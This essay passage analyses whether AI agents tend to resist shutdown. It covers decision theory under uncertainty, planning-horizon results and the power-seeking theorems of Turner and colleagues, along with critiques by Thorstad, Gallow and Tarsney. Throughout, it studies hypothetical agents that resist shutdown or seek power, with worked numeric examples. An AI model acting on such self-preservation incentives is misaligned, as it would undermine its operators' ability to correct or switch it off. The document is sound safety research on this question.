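In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980), the economist Larry Epstein asked how a decision should change when the decision-maker expects better information later. He called one signal more informative than another if everyone does at least as well with it, whatever their decision. For an all-or-nothing choice, he found that if waiting is best with a poor signal, it is still best with a better one. Better information can raise the value of waiting, but it can't raise the value of an irreversible act, because there is no later decision to improve. This result covers an agent choosing between a permanent shutdown and staying on.

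Choices about how much to do are more complicated. In one of Epstein's models, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways and can pave more later but never less. Better future information leads the planner to pave less now. In another, a person divides wealth between three periods and will learn something about the return on savings before the second decision. Better information gives the person a reason to save more at first, because spending is irreversible. But it also improves what the person can expect from any given amount of savings, which reduces the need to save.

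Whether better information raises or lowers first-period savings depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses value as a person gets richer. Savings rise if risk aversion is below 1, fall if it is above 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1. Suppose money kept until the last period is equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter, with no interest before that and no discounting. A person with a risk aversion of 2 saves 71.1% of their wealth in the first period if they won't learn the return before choosing their second-period spending, and 70.3% if they will. With a risk aversion of ½, the same information raises first-period savings from 71.9% to 73.8%.

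Shutdown is all or nothing, but an agent can split a computing budget between now and later. Expecting to learn more could make it save less for later. This exception probably doesn't apply to an agent that adds up its rewards, if those rewards rise in proportion to the resources it uses, because such an agent is risk-neutral.

Economists disagree about how common the exceptions are. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the exceptions are "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice. They show that the conditions earlier economists thought necessary for learning to favour flexibility are only sufficient, so learning can favour flexibility without them. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* links one kind of failure to a low willingness to shift consumption between periods, which fits Epstein's more risk-averse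 savers.

### Not knowing how long the run will last

An agent may also be unsure how likely its run is to end for reasons it can't influence, such as hardware failure. Suppose the chance per step is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and stays the same throughout. The average is 10.5%, and an agent that used this average would put its chance of surviving 50 steps at 0.895⁵⁰, or about 0.004. The correct figure is the average of the two survival chances:

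½ × 0.99⁵⁰ + ½ × 0.80⁵⁰ ≈ 0.30

Almost all of it comes from the 1% model, because under the other model the agent would almost certainly have failed by then. The further ahead the agent looks, the larger the safer model's share becomes.

Uncertainty about the failure rate can reverse an agent's decision about shutdown. The agent in the earlier calculations earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and can cut its chance of shutdown by 0.5 at a loss of 10. If it knew that the failure rate was 10.5%, resisting would gain it about 3.9 before subtracting that loss, so it would comply. If it instead thinks that rates of 1% and 20% are equally likely, the average is still 10.5%, but the expected gain rises to about 13.3 and it resists.

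The agent also learns from its own survival. After ten steps without a failure, the probability it assigns to the 1% model rises from 50% to about 89%, and the gain from resisting rises to about 22.2. An agent willing to comply at the start might therefore become unwilling later, with no change in its goals.

Uncertainty can also shorten the horizon. An agent sure of the 1% rate would gain about 24.6 by resisting, and that gain is nearly halved if it thinks a 20% rate is equally likely. If it saw similar machines fail and came to think the 20% rate was four times as likely as the 1% rate, the gain would fall to about 6.4, and it would comply. If the rate changed at random at every step instead of staying fixed, the agent would be right to use the 10.5% average.

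### Shorter plans from unreliable models

All these calculations assume that the agent can correctly work out the consequences of its models over many steps. When it estimates its model from limited data, planning far ahead can make its decisions worse.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the discount factor used to judge an agent's performance from the one the agent plans with. Planning with a lower discount factor can only hurt performance if the agent's model is perfect, but it can help if the model is estimated, because it reduces overfitting, the mistake of choosing a plan that fits accidents in the data.

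A higher planning discount factor γ provably enlarges the set of policies that could be optimal under some possible model. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy takes the largest immediate reward in every state. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be optimal when γ is high enough. With more candidates, a bad policy is more likely to look best by chance.

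Their upper bound on the resulting loss has two parts. One is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which falls to zero as the planning γ approaches the γ used for judging performance. The other comes from errors in the model. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations and contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 but 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate γ, which rises as the agent gets more data. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on 1,000 randomly generated problems, estimating each model from between 5 and 50 runs of ten steps.

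Later work supports this. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that intermediate discount factors worked best and that the best value rose with the amount of data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the benefit depends on features of the problem and the data, as well as the amount of data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of past data and found that the best discount factor fell as the noise in a learned model increased. Lefebvre and Durand's *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extended the theory to agents that see only part of the world's state and concluded that a shorter horizon might help them especially.

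The planning agent in *HaM-World* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. It searches a few steps ahead in a learned model, acts, and then plans again from what it observes. It normally searches six steps ahead. On all four tasks tested, it performed best when searching 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at six.

If designers lower an agent's planning γ to improve accuracy, they may also remove its incentive to resist shutdown, as the drop from 0.99 to 0.9 did in the earlier example. But they would have reason to raise γ again as the model improved, so this protection would weaken as the agent became more capable. A short search is weaker evidence than a low discount factor that an agent will accept shutdown, because many planners add a learned estimate of all later reward at the end of the search.

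Shutdown may also be an exception to the case for short plans. In Lefebvre and Durand's analysis, a short horizon loses little when an agent's acts barely affect which states follow, but whether the agent is on or off affects every later state. An agent also needs very little data to predict that it will complete no more work once it is permanently off. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a method that sets the planning horizon separately for each state, based on the size of the model's errors near that state. An agent built this way could plan only a few steps ahead in most of its work and still plan far ahead wherever its model was reliable, which might include deciding whether to allow its own shutdown.

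## Theorems that count reward functions

The calculations so far covered one goal at a time, but the basic argument is about most goals. Gallow proved that infinitely many sets of desires favour each side, so a simple count can't show what most goals favour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, avoided this problem by sorting reward functions into finite groups and counting within each group. They proved that if an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, at least half of the reward functions in every group favour avoiding permanent shutdown, as long as the agent has somewhere else to end up. The share is often much larger.

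### Options and power

Turner and colleagues work with finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions. A reward function here is a list of numbers, one for each state. They do not specify the numbers at first, so that they can compare the best policies under different reward functions.

A policy's visit distribution lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. For example, an agent that starts in state A and alternates between A and B at γ = 0.9 makes about 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the policy is worth 2 × 5.26 + 1 × 4.74, or about 15.3.

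The rewards determine how much each visit is worth but not which visits are possible, so the set of visit distributions open to an agent describes its options. An agent in a terminal state, which it can never leave, has only one such distribution.

Power, in their sense, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If *V*(*R*, *s*) is the most discounted reward an agent can get from state *s* under reward function *R*, then

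Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [*V*(*R*, *s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an amount per step, so power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, a terminal state has a power of ½. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is ⅔, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers. With ten states to choose from, it is about 0.91.

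An act can lead to more power without being optimal for most reward functions. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one act led to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the first was optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, and an act can raise the average while being worse for most of them. Power also depends on which reward functions are included. If the only one rewarded being off and nothing else, the off state would have the most power.

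### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, so that they don't have to choose a particular set of candidates. They call the resulting reward functions an orbit. One act "tends to be optimal" over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first act as favour the second. This definition covers any starting reward function, but it gives every member of an orbit equal weight. They acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

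Their theorem about options compares two acts. Suppose one turns the agent off for good and the other takes it to a room where it can stay in either of two states. If a reward function favours the off state, swapping the rewards of that state and the first state in the room produces a reward function that favours the room. Each reward function that favours being off can therefore be matched with its own counterpart that favours staying on, and some that favour staying on are left unmatched.

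In general, once the states are relabelled, the visit distributions available after the act that leaves more options must include a copy of those available after the other act. The act that leaves more options then tends to be optimal for every γ from 0 to 1, provided the agent can reach the states that follow either act only by taking one of the two at the start. It also tends to lead to more power, provided the agent can't return to its starting point after the other act.

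An exact copy must match at every step. If the agent had to walk down a corridor before reaching the room, the timing would differ and the theorem might not apply. In such cases the horizon matters. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post by the paper's lead author, Alexander Turner, gives an example in which an agent can take some candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. When γ is close to 0, each act is best for half of all reward functions, because only the next state's reward matters. When γ is close to 1, waiting is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because it leads to two of the three final outcomes.

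### Shutdown as one outcome in ten

Turner and colleagues get a more general result by assuming the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. Corridors then make no difference, because only the agent's long-run behaviour affects the average. If the larger of two separate sets of long-run behaviours contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, agents tend to end up in the larger set.

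It follows that if there are at least two states in which the agent could stay forever, then for each of them, at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there. If there are at least three such states, strictly more favour ending up elsewhere in at least some orbits. Permanent shutdown is one such state, and because the agent can never leave it, avoiding it in the long run means never entering it.

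Suppose an agent can reach any of ten terminal states, one of which is shutdown, and all ten have different rewards. It will go to the one with the highest reward. Of the 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten rewards, 362,880, or exactly one in ten, make shutdown the best state. The share is the same if the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Turner's blog post gives a similar example from noughts and crosses, in which a move that keeps five final positions within reach is best for 50% of reward functions, and each move that ends the game immediately is best for 10%.

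This result doesn't depend on giving zero reward to an agent that is off. The off state has its own reward, which the agent keeps collecting at every step, so adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change the result.

But average reward removes an important reason to comply, because a one-time loss of 10 units of reward, or even 10,000, doesn't change an average over an endless future.

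The result doesn't cover temporary shutdowns either, because an agent leaves the off state when its operators restart it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot idling in the middle of a room. They prove that the robot tends not to stay in that spot forever, but it may still pass through.

For γ slightly below 1, they prove a weaker result, which covers only power. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an act that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the question of which act is optimal to future work. According to Turner's blog post, an earlier version of the paper included a result about optimal acts for γ close enough to 1, but that result assumed that each state's reward was an independent draw from the same distribution.

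The discount factor γ may need to be very close to 1 before an agent prefers to stay on. Suppose being off gives a reward of 0.90 per step, and the best alternative gives 0.91 per step, but only after one step with no reward. An agent that maximises average reward stays on, but one that discounts future reward does so only if γ is above about 0.989. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

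### Agents that don't find the best policy

Real agents rarely find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument still applies as long as an agent's decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that someone can redirect it by changing its inputs.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating an apple or eating a cherry. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A fruit has the highest utility in four of them, so an agent that maximises utility avoids the ghost in those four. In general, suppose that every input that leads to one set of outcomes has *n* shuffled versions that lead to another set, and that no two inputs share a version. Then at least *n* times as many inputs lead to the second set as to the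 first.

An agent that always chose the *worst* outcome would also avoid the ghost in four of the six cases, because the ghost has the lowest utility in only two. An agent that chose at random would avoid it two-thirds of the time. The majority therefore arises because two of the three outcomes avoid the ghost, and it doesn't require the agent to value survival or even to choose well. The theorem would not apply to a procedure that chose the ghost whatever its inputs, because that procedure would not be retargetable.

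A learning agent's skill still affects whether changing its rewards can redirect it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it prefer another room. An algorithm that can reach a sword in a nearby room may leave the first room if someone swaps the sword's reward with that of a key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. In their view, the agents of 2022 were safe to train because they couldn't learn the complex behaviour needed to avoid being shut down against their designers' wishes, even when the best policy would have included it.

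The count also depends on whether the rewards are for actions or for final outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can climb down a ladder or take one of four other actions. If the rewards are for actions, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four as favour climbing down. That would be true even if those four actions were fatal, whereas most reward functions over final outcomes would then favour climbing down, which keeps the agent alive.

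### Goals that training leaves open

Designers don't choose goals at random, and training further narrows the goals an agent might learn. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal.

Several goals can fit the same training. In the game CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and went to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training.

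They then put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. All the states it can reach from there are also new. The rewards for those states had no effect on the agent's behaviour in training, so shuffling them produces other goals that fit the training equally well.

The proof swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and a state that the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Let *N* be the discounted number of visits it can make to the other state, counting a visit on the next step as 1. If the agent arrives there on the third step and stays, *N* is γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 at γ = 0.9.

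- Before the swap, suppose shutdown has a reward of 9 and the other state has a reward of 1. Shutdown is worth 9 and staying on is worth 8.1, so the agent shuts down.
- After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and staying on is worth 9 × 8.1 = 72.9, so the agent stays on.

The swap works whenever *N* is above 1. If shutdown was optimal before, its reward must have been the larger of the two, and the agent can now collect that reward more than once by staying on. At γ = 0.5, *N* is only 0.5 and the swap can fail. For example, if the reward is 9 for shutdown and 6 for the other state, shutdown is worth 9 and staying on is worth 3. After the swap, shutdown is worth 6 and staying on is worth 4.5, so shutdown is still optimal.

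If *n* states meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with *n* different goals that favour staying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals then favour staying on, which is 90% for nine states and 99% for 99. As γ rises, more states meet the condition, so this minimum increases.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are never negative. If all rewards are between 0.1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, an agent that runs forever collects at least 10, while one that shuts down collects at most 1, so staying on is better under every assignment of rewards. Subtracting 1.1 from every reward makes shutdown better under every assignment, because running forever then loses at least 10 and shutting down loses at most 1. The same zero-point problem arises in training small agents, and it occurs here because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

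Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. This assumption excludes many ordinary shutdown requests. An agent asked to shut down halfway through a familiar repair job can carry on into states it knows from training, whose rewards are no longer free to vary. Whether it resists then depends on what it has learned to value about finishing the job.

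### What the agent has to know

The agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems know how their world works and can see which state they are in. Their actions may have random results, but they know the probabilities. Only someone trying to predict an agent is uncertain about its goals.

An appendix considers an agent that is still learning. If it goes left, it can easily reach either of two final states. If it goes right, it can reach three, but two of them each require finding one particular act among an astronomically large number. Going right gives more power to an agent that knows everything, but an agent that hasn't found those two acts has more power if it goes left, because it knows how to reach two final states there and only one on the right.

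Limited knowledge can also change how often shutdown is the best choice. In the example with ten terminal states, suppose the agent knows every state's reward but not which act leads to which of the nine running states. If it can't undo its choice, staying on is worth the average of those nine rewards. When the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown beats that average half the time, so staying on is no longer better for most reward functions. If the agent can first find out where its acts lead, shutdown is again best in only one case in ten.

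When an agent's model is uncertain, most of the reward functions in the majority that favours self-preservation can therefore do so because surviving lets the agent learn before choosing. The theorems don't analyse this effect. They are hard to extend to it because the agent's situation then includes its beliefs, which can take infinitely many values. Turner and Tadepalli say that their main theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but that they don't yet see how to apply it to agents that see only part of an infinite one.

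### Changing the count by adding states

Thorstad has written the most detailed criticism of these theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argued that the leading ones face five challenges, and he has developed the objections in later papers. One objection is that the claim that an agent will avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that it will seek to disempower humanity, and the theorems don't connect the two. He is right, but the question here is only about shutdown.

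Another objection concerns the method of counting. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so most reward functions favour entering it. With 91 such states and nine running states, for example, Dreamland contains the best outcome for 91 reward functions in 100.

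Thorstad sees two replies for defenders of the theorems. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could solve the problem by adding Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second reply, but he thinks defenders who use it give up the counting method that produced the original result.

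I think a version of the second reply succeeds, but it needs an extra assumption. In part of their Montezuma's Revenge analysis, Turner and Tadepalli make the reward depend only on which items the agent holds, so two screens with the same items always have the same reward. Likewise, if an agent's goals are about repaired faults or moved files, the states in Dreamland all have the same reward and count as one outcome. The running states still count separately if they differ in what has happened to the faults and files.

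The conclusion then applies to goals about things the agent can change while running, not to reward functions in general. The fraction of reward functions that favor shutdown also depends on a choice about which differences between outcomes matter. If the nine running states in the earlier example count as a single outcome, "job done", shutdown is best for half of the reward functions instead of a tenth.

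### From the count to a particular agent

Even if everyone agreed on how to count reward functions, the count might not tell us much about any particular agent. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, whatever agents with the same numbers assigned to different outcomes would do. Thorstad compares this to a person choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Suppose the person values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but the person couldn't easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options doesn't make a crime much more likely either.

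Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They offer the count as a guide to an arbitrary reward function when nothing else is known about it, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

But some of what we know about designers may make avoiding shutdown more likely. An agent whose reward function ranks being off above everything else does no work, so designers have a strong reason not to use such a function. A useful agent must prefer some outcome in which it runs to being off, so avoiding shutdown may be more common among useful agents than in the count. Designers could get an agent that both works and accepts shutdown by making being off the best outcome only after an operator has asked for it. Whether agents come to value being off in that case depends on their training.

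Thorstad thinks training can teach such a preference, and that Krakovna and Kramar are wrong to treat all compatible goals as equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad asks what you would do if you came across an unattended albino snake. You have never faced that exact choice, but you have learned about theft and would probably leave the snake alone. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. It could learn to respect shutdown requests in the same way.

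CoinRun partly supports both sides. The agents learned a goal that their designers hadn't intended, and training hadn't exposed the difference. But that goal was closely related to the intended one, not a random reshuffling of rewards.

Krakovna and Kramar assume for simplicity that all goals are equally likely, but their conclusion can hold without this assumption. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is matched with its own nine goals that favour staying on, and training makes the shutdown goal *w* times as likely as each of the nine. The chance that the agent accepts shutdown is then at most *w*/(*w* + 9). This is 10% when all the goals are equally likely and 50% when *w* is 9. For a 99% chance of acceptance, *w* would have to be at least 891. General moral training might achieve this, but practice with shutdown requests would be more direct, and Thorstad agrees with proposals to include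 more of that practice in training.

Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he took them to suggest that an intelligent agent would "very probably resist correction", because most possible goals conflict with ours. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

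His reason was that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that rewards change a neural network during training, but the trained network may not pursue reward in new situations. They speculate that different training rewards would still produce different internal goals, in which case the counting argument might apply to those goals. Krakovna and Kramar's version also concerns the goals an agent learns, but it has to assume that the agent learns a goal. The original theorem applies most directly to a planner that takes an explicit reward function and searches for the highest-scoring policy, because no training comes between the reward function and what the planner does.

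## How the conclusion depends on what an agent's goals are about

Turner and colleagues attached rewards to states, and most of their reward functions favour staying switched on because a running agent can reach more states. But an agent may care about more than states, such as the faults being repaired. It may also care about the route to a state, such as whether anyone deceives the operator along the way, or about its own acts, such as doing as the operator asks. When goals can be about routes and acts, randomly chosen goals favour survival less often, and in some models they don't favour it at all.

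### States, histories and acts

Suppose an agent receives a shutdown request on Monday. If it complies, it stays off for good. If it stays on, on Tuesday it can either repair one of four faults in a program or switch itself off. The program can end up in five states, one for each repair and one with no repair.

If the agent's goals are only about end states, it never has a reason to comply on Monday, because it can still reach all five end states on Tuesday. If every ranking of the end states is equally likely, four in five agents strictly prefer to stay on. The remaining one in five ranks the unrepaired program highest and is indifferent about which day it switches off.

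A goal can instead be about a whole history, meaning the complete sequence of events. "Off on Monday" and "off on Tuesday" are then different outcomes, and an agent may prefer one to the other. There are six possible histories, and complying on Monday is best for one in six randomly chosen goals. The incentive to stay on is therefore weaker, but still strong.

The pull toward self-preservation disappears if goals are about the agent's commands and the model lets the agent keep issuing them while it is off. Many formal models do this because they require an action at every step, even when it has no effect. For example, an agent that chooses between two commands at each of three steps has eight possible sequences. If the first command decides whether it shuts down, four sequences begin with complying and four with resisting, so each choice is best for half of all random goals. This result depends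 partly on the modeling convention, since a real machine issues no commands once it is off. If commands stop at shutdown, complying leads to one sequence and resisting to four, so complying is best for only one in five random goals.

Random goals also split evenly between favoring compliance and favoring refusal if they are only about whether the agent complies with a shutdown request. An agent that values obeying the request for its own sake has such a goal, but counting end states leaves these goals out.

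However, if goals can be about anything, then whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks the resulting history above all others. Saying that an agent maximises utility therefore predicts nothing without an assumption about which goals are likely.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow builds his model on this broader view of goals. A "world" in his model is a complete way things might turn out, and an agent's desires assign each world a number. In a "small world" decision, different acts can lead to the same world. In a "grand world" decision, each world includes the agent's choice, so two acts never lead to the same one. Gallow thinks real agents face grand world decisions. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources, and a model shouldn't rule that preference out.

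The distinction affects an agent's choice between Thornley's three options, Leave, Prevent and Cause. If the agent cares only about what happens once the button is pressed or left unpressed, Leave is never its single best act, because either Prevent or Cause makes the result it prefers more likely. If it also cares about what it did to the button, Leave can be best.

Gallow then supposes that we know almost nothing about the agent's desires. We expect every world to satisfy them equally well, we think a world is as likely to exceed that expectation by any given amount as to fall short by that amount, and learning the value of one world gives us no information about the value of another. He proves that, under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric quantities,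 so it is as likely to be positive as negative.

An agent choosing between shutting down and staying on, with no further choices to follow, therefore has exactly a 50% chance of choosing each. Gallow also proves that each act in a grand world decision with *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. In the grand world version of Thornley's choice, Leave has at least a 25% chance.

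### Three biases, none of them towards survival

With more than two acts, or with choices that follow one another, some acts become more likely than others. Gallow finds three such biases.

An agent with random desires is more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the value of each world is drawn independently from the same bell curve. An act certain to lead to one world has that world's value, while an act that might lead to several has an average of their values, which varies less. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If one act has a certain result and two others each have two equally likely results, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%.

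Gallow sees no reason why an agent's survival should leave less to chance than its shutdown. If the agent is new and disruptive, keeping it running may make the future harder to predict, and a bias towards leaving less to chance would then favour shutdown.

An agent with random desires will also tend to prefer keeping them, as Bostrom had suggested. Suppose it can keep its desires and choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Three worlds are then possible: it keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If the values it assigns to these worlds follow the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that its favourite is one where it keeps its desires. Gallow accepts that such an agent may resist a shutdown whose purpose is to change its desires. He therefore finds a bias towards resisting some modifications,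 but no general bias towards survival.

The third bias is towards having more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are five prizes and the agent must take one. Only one of its five possible plans takes the first prize, so if each plan is equally likely to be best, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

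This holds for a "resolute" agent, which picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent, which predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, also waits with probability 4/5 here, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other four.

If shutdown were the first prize, this bias would favour staying on. But Gallow shows that it can also favour risking death. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for at most four rounds. It therefore has five possible plans, from never playing to playing all four rounds. If it is equally likely to choose each plan, it has a 4/5 chance of playing at least once and about a 28% chance of dying overall. Gallow notes that a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute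 one to take the safe option at the start.

The example depends heavily on the grand world assumption. Suppose a survivor can go on to do any one of ten jobs, whether or not it has played. If the agent's goals are only about which job gets done, there are eleven outcomes: the ten jobs, and no job if it dies. Death is best for one in eleven random goals, and the agent takes the safe option for the rest. The bias towards roulette appears only if the agent may value "did the job after one round of roulette" quite differently from "did the job", and few goals that anyone would train an agent to have depend much on that difference.

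Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but either answer is still very unlikely.

### Whether the models contain the right acts

A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that none of Gallow's models include acts like those on Bostrom's list, which help an agent pursue its goals later. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers and lasting a million steps. An agent could make small changes to the numbers, or first improve its technology and then make larger changes. The commenter expected most random utility functions to favour improving the technology first.

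Gallow replied that his results apply to every decision, not just one model. An agent is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, whether or not they seek power. In the commenter's world, he expected two opposing biases. More plans might begin with the power-seeking act, which would favor it, but those plans would leave more to chance, which would count against it. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

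The commenter answered that the right test is how often the best plan begins with a particular act, not how two complete plans compare. Gallow's own game with prizes supports this. The plan that takes the first prize is evenly matched against each of the other plans separately, but four times out of five the best plan begins by waiting.

The commenter also suggested removing both biases by making every result certain and keeping the number of available acts the same, and still expected better technology to be favored. Whether it is depends on whether agents value similar worlds similarly. Suppose small changes can produce either of two nearly identical worlds, and large changes either of two very different worlds. If the values of all four worlds are independent, as in Gallow's model, each kind of change is best half the time. If the nearly identical worlds have the same value, large changes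 are best two-thirds of the time.

An agent whose goals are about its work has little reason to distinguish between the worlds in which it is off, as with the states in Dreamland. The objection therefore succeeds for agents that value similar worlds similarly. It is reasonable to assume this of most things people would call goals.

### Power in decision trees

Tarsney uses a different model, in which an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery over possible final outcomes, and the set of lotteries it can choose from defines its situation. The agent maximises expected utility. Turner and colleagues need rewards that add up over time, but Tarsney doesn't, because the agent's utility can depend on the final outcome in any way.

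He draws the utility function at random under three conditions: swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines four ways in which one situation, A, can give an agent more power than another, B.

| Relation | What it requires | What a random agent does |
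|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A also offers all small variations on every lottery in B | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling B's outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling B's outcomes | Is more likely to choose A |

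Suppose an agent is looking after some files, which may be moved, deleted or left untouched. If it shuts down, the chances of these outcomes are 20%, 20% and 60%. If it stays on, it can get the same chances by doing nothing, or make any of the three outcomes certain. Interiority holds, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes prefers to stay on. With utilities of 1 for moved, 0.5 for deleted and 0 for untouched, shutting down has an expected utility of 0.3, while staying on has an expected utility of 1. The agent would accept up to a 70% risk of its worst outcome, leaving the files untouched, to stay on.

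If shutdown is instead certain to leave the files untouched, only inclusion holds. For one in three random goals, that outcome is the best one, and the agent has no reason to prefer staying on or shutting down. If it tosses a coin in those cases, it stays on five times out of six overall.

Relabelling weakens the result, because agents aren't always more likely to choose what gives them more options. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can either accept a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3, or choose between two other lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The pair gives it more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the single lottery, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the pair, so each choice is equally likely.

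Gallow thinks results like these can be uninteresting, because power defined as a cost-free ability to pursue one's ends is useful by definition, and the same is true of cost-free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary. He replies that they are still informative, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful situation will accept some loss or risk to reach it.

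### Being off and doing nothing

Tarsney's case for survival assumes that a running agent can do nothing and so get the same lottery over outcomes as if it were off. In Gallow's grand world decisions, this is impossible by definition. Each outcome is a world that includes whether the agent complied with shutdown, so no world that follows shutdown can also follow staying on.

If Tarsney's outcomes recorded the agent's choice, neither inclusion nor interiority could hold between staying on and being off. Permuted interiority would fail too, because a running agent can't give any probability to worlds in which it complied, and so can't vary its lotteries in every direction. Only permuted inclusion could still hold, and it implies only that a random agent is at least as likely to stay on as to shut down. For example, the agent that received a request on Monday never strictly prefers to comply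 if its goals are about end states, but does one time in six if they are about histories.

Which model fits better depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about its files has no reason to distinguish being idle from being off, as long as the same thing happens to the files. An agent that cares about obeying a request is closer to Gallow's model, because ignoring the request and then doing nothing is still disobedience.

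Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He accepts that no choice would then be certain. But he argues that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to like power as to dislike it, so such agents might still choose power more often than not. He leaves a full treatment to later work. His reasoning assumes we know nothing about the agent, but designers who train an agent to accept shutdown have a reason to expect one attitude more than the other.

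### Where power gives no answer

Many choices can't be ranked by power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict what random agents prefer, unless we know more about where their utilities come from.

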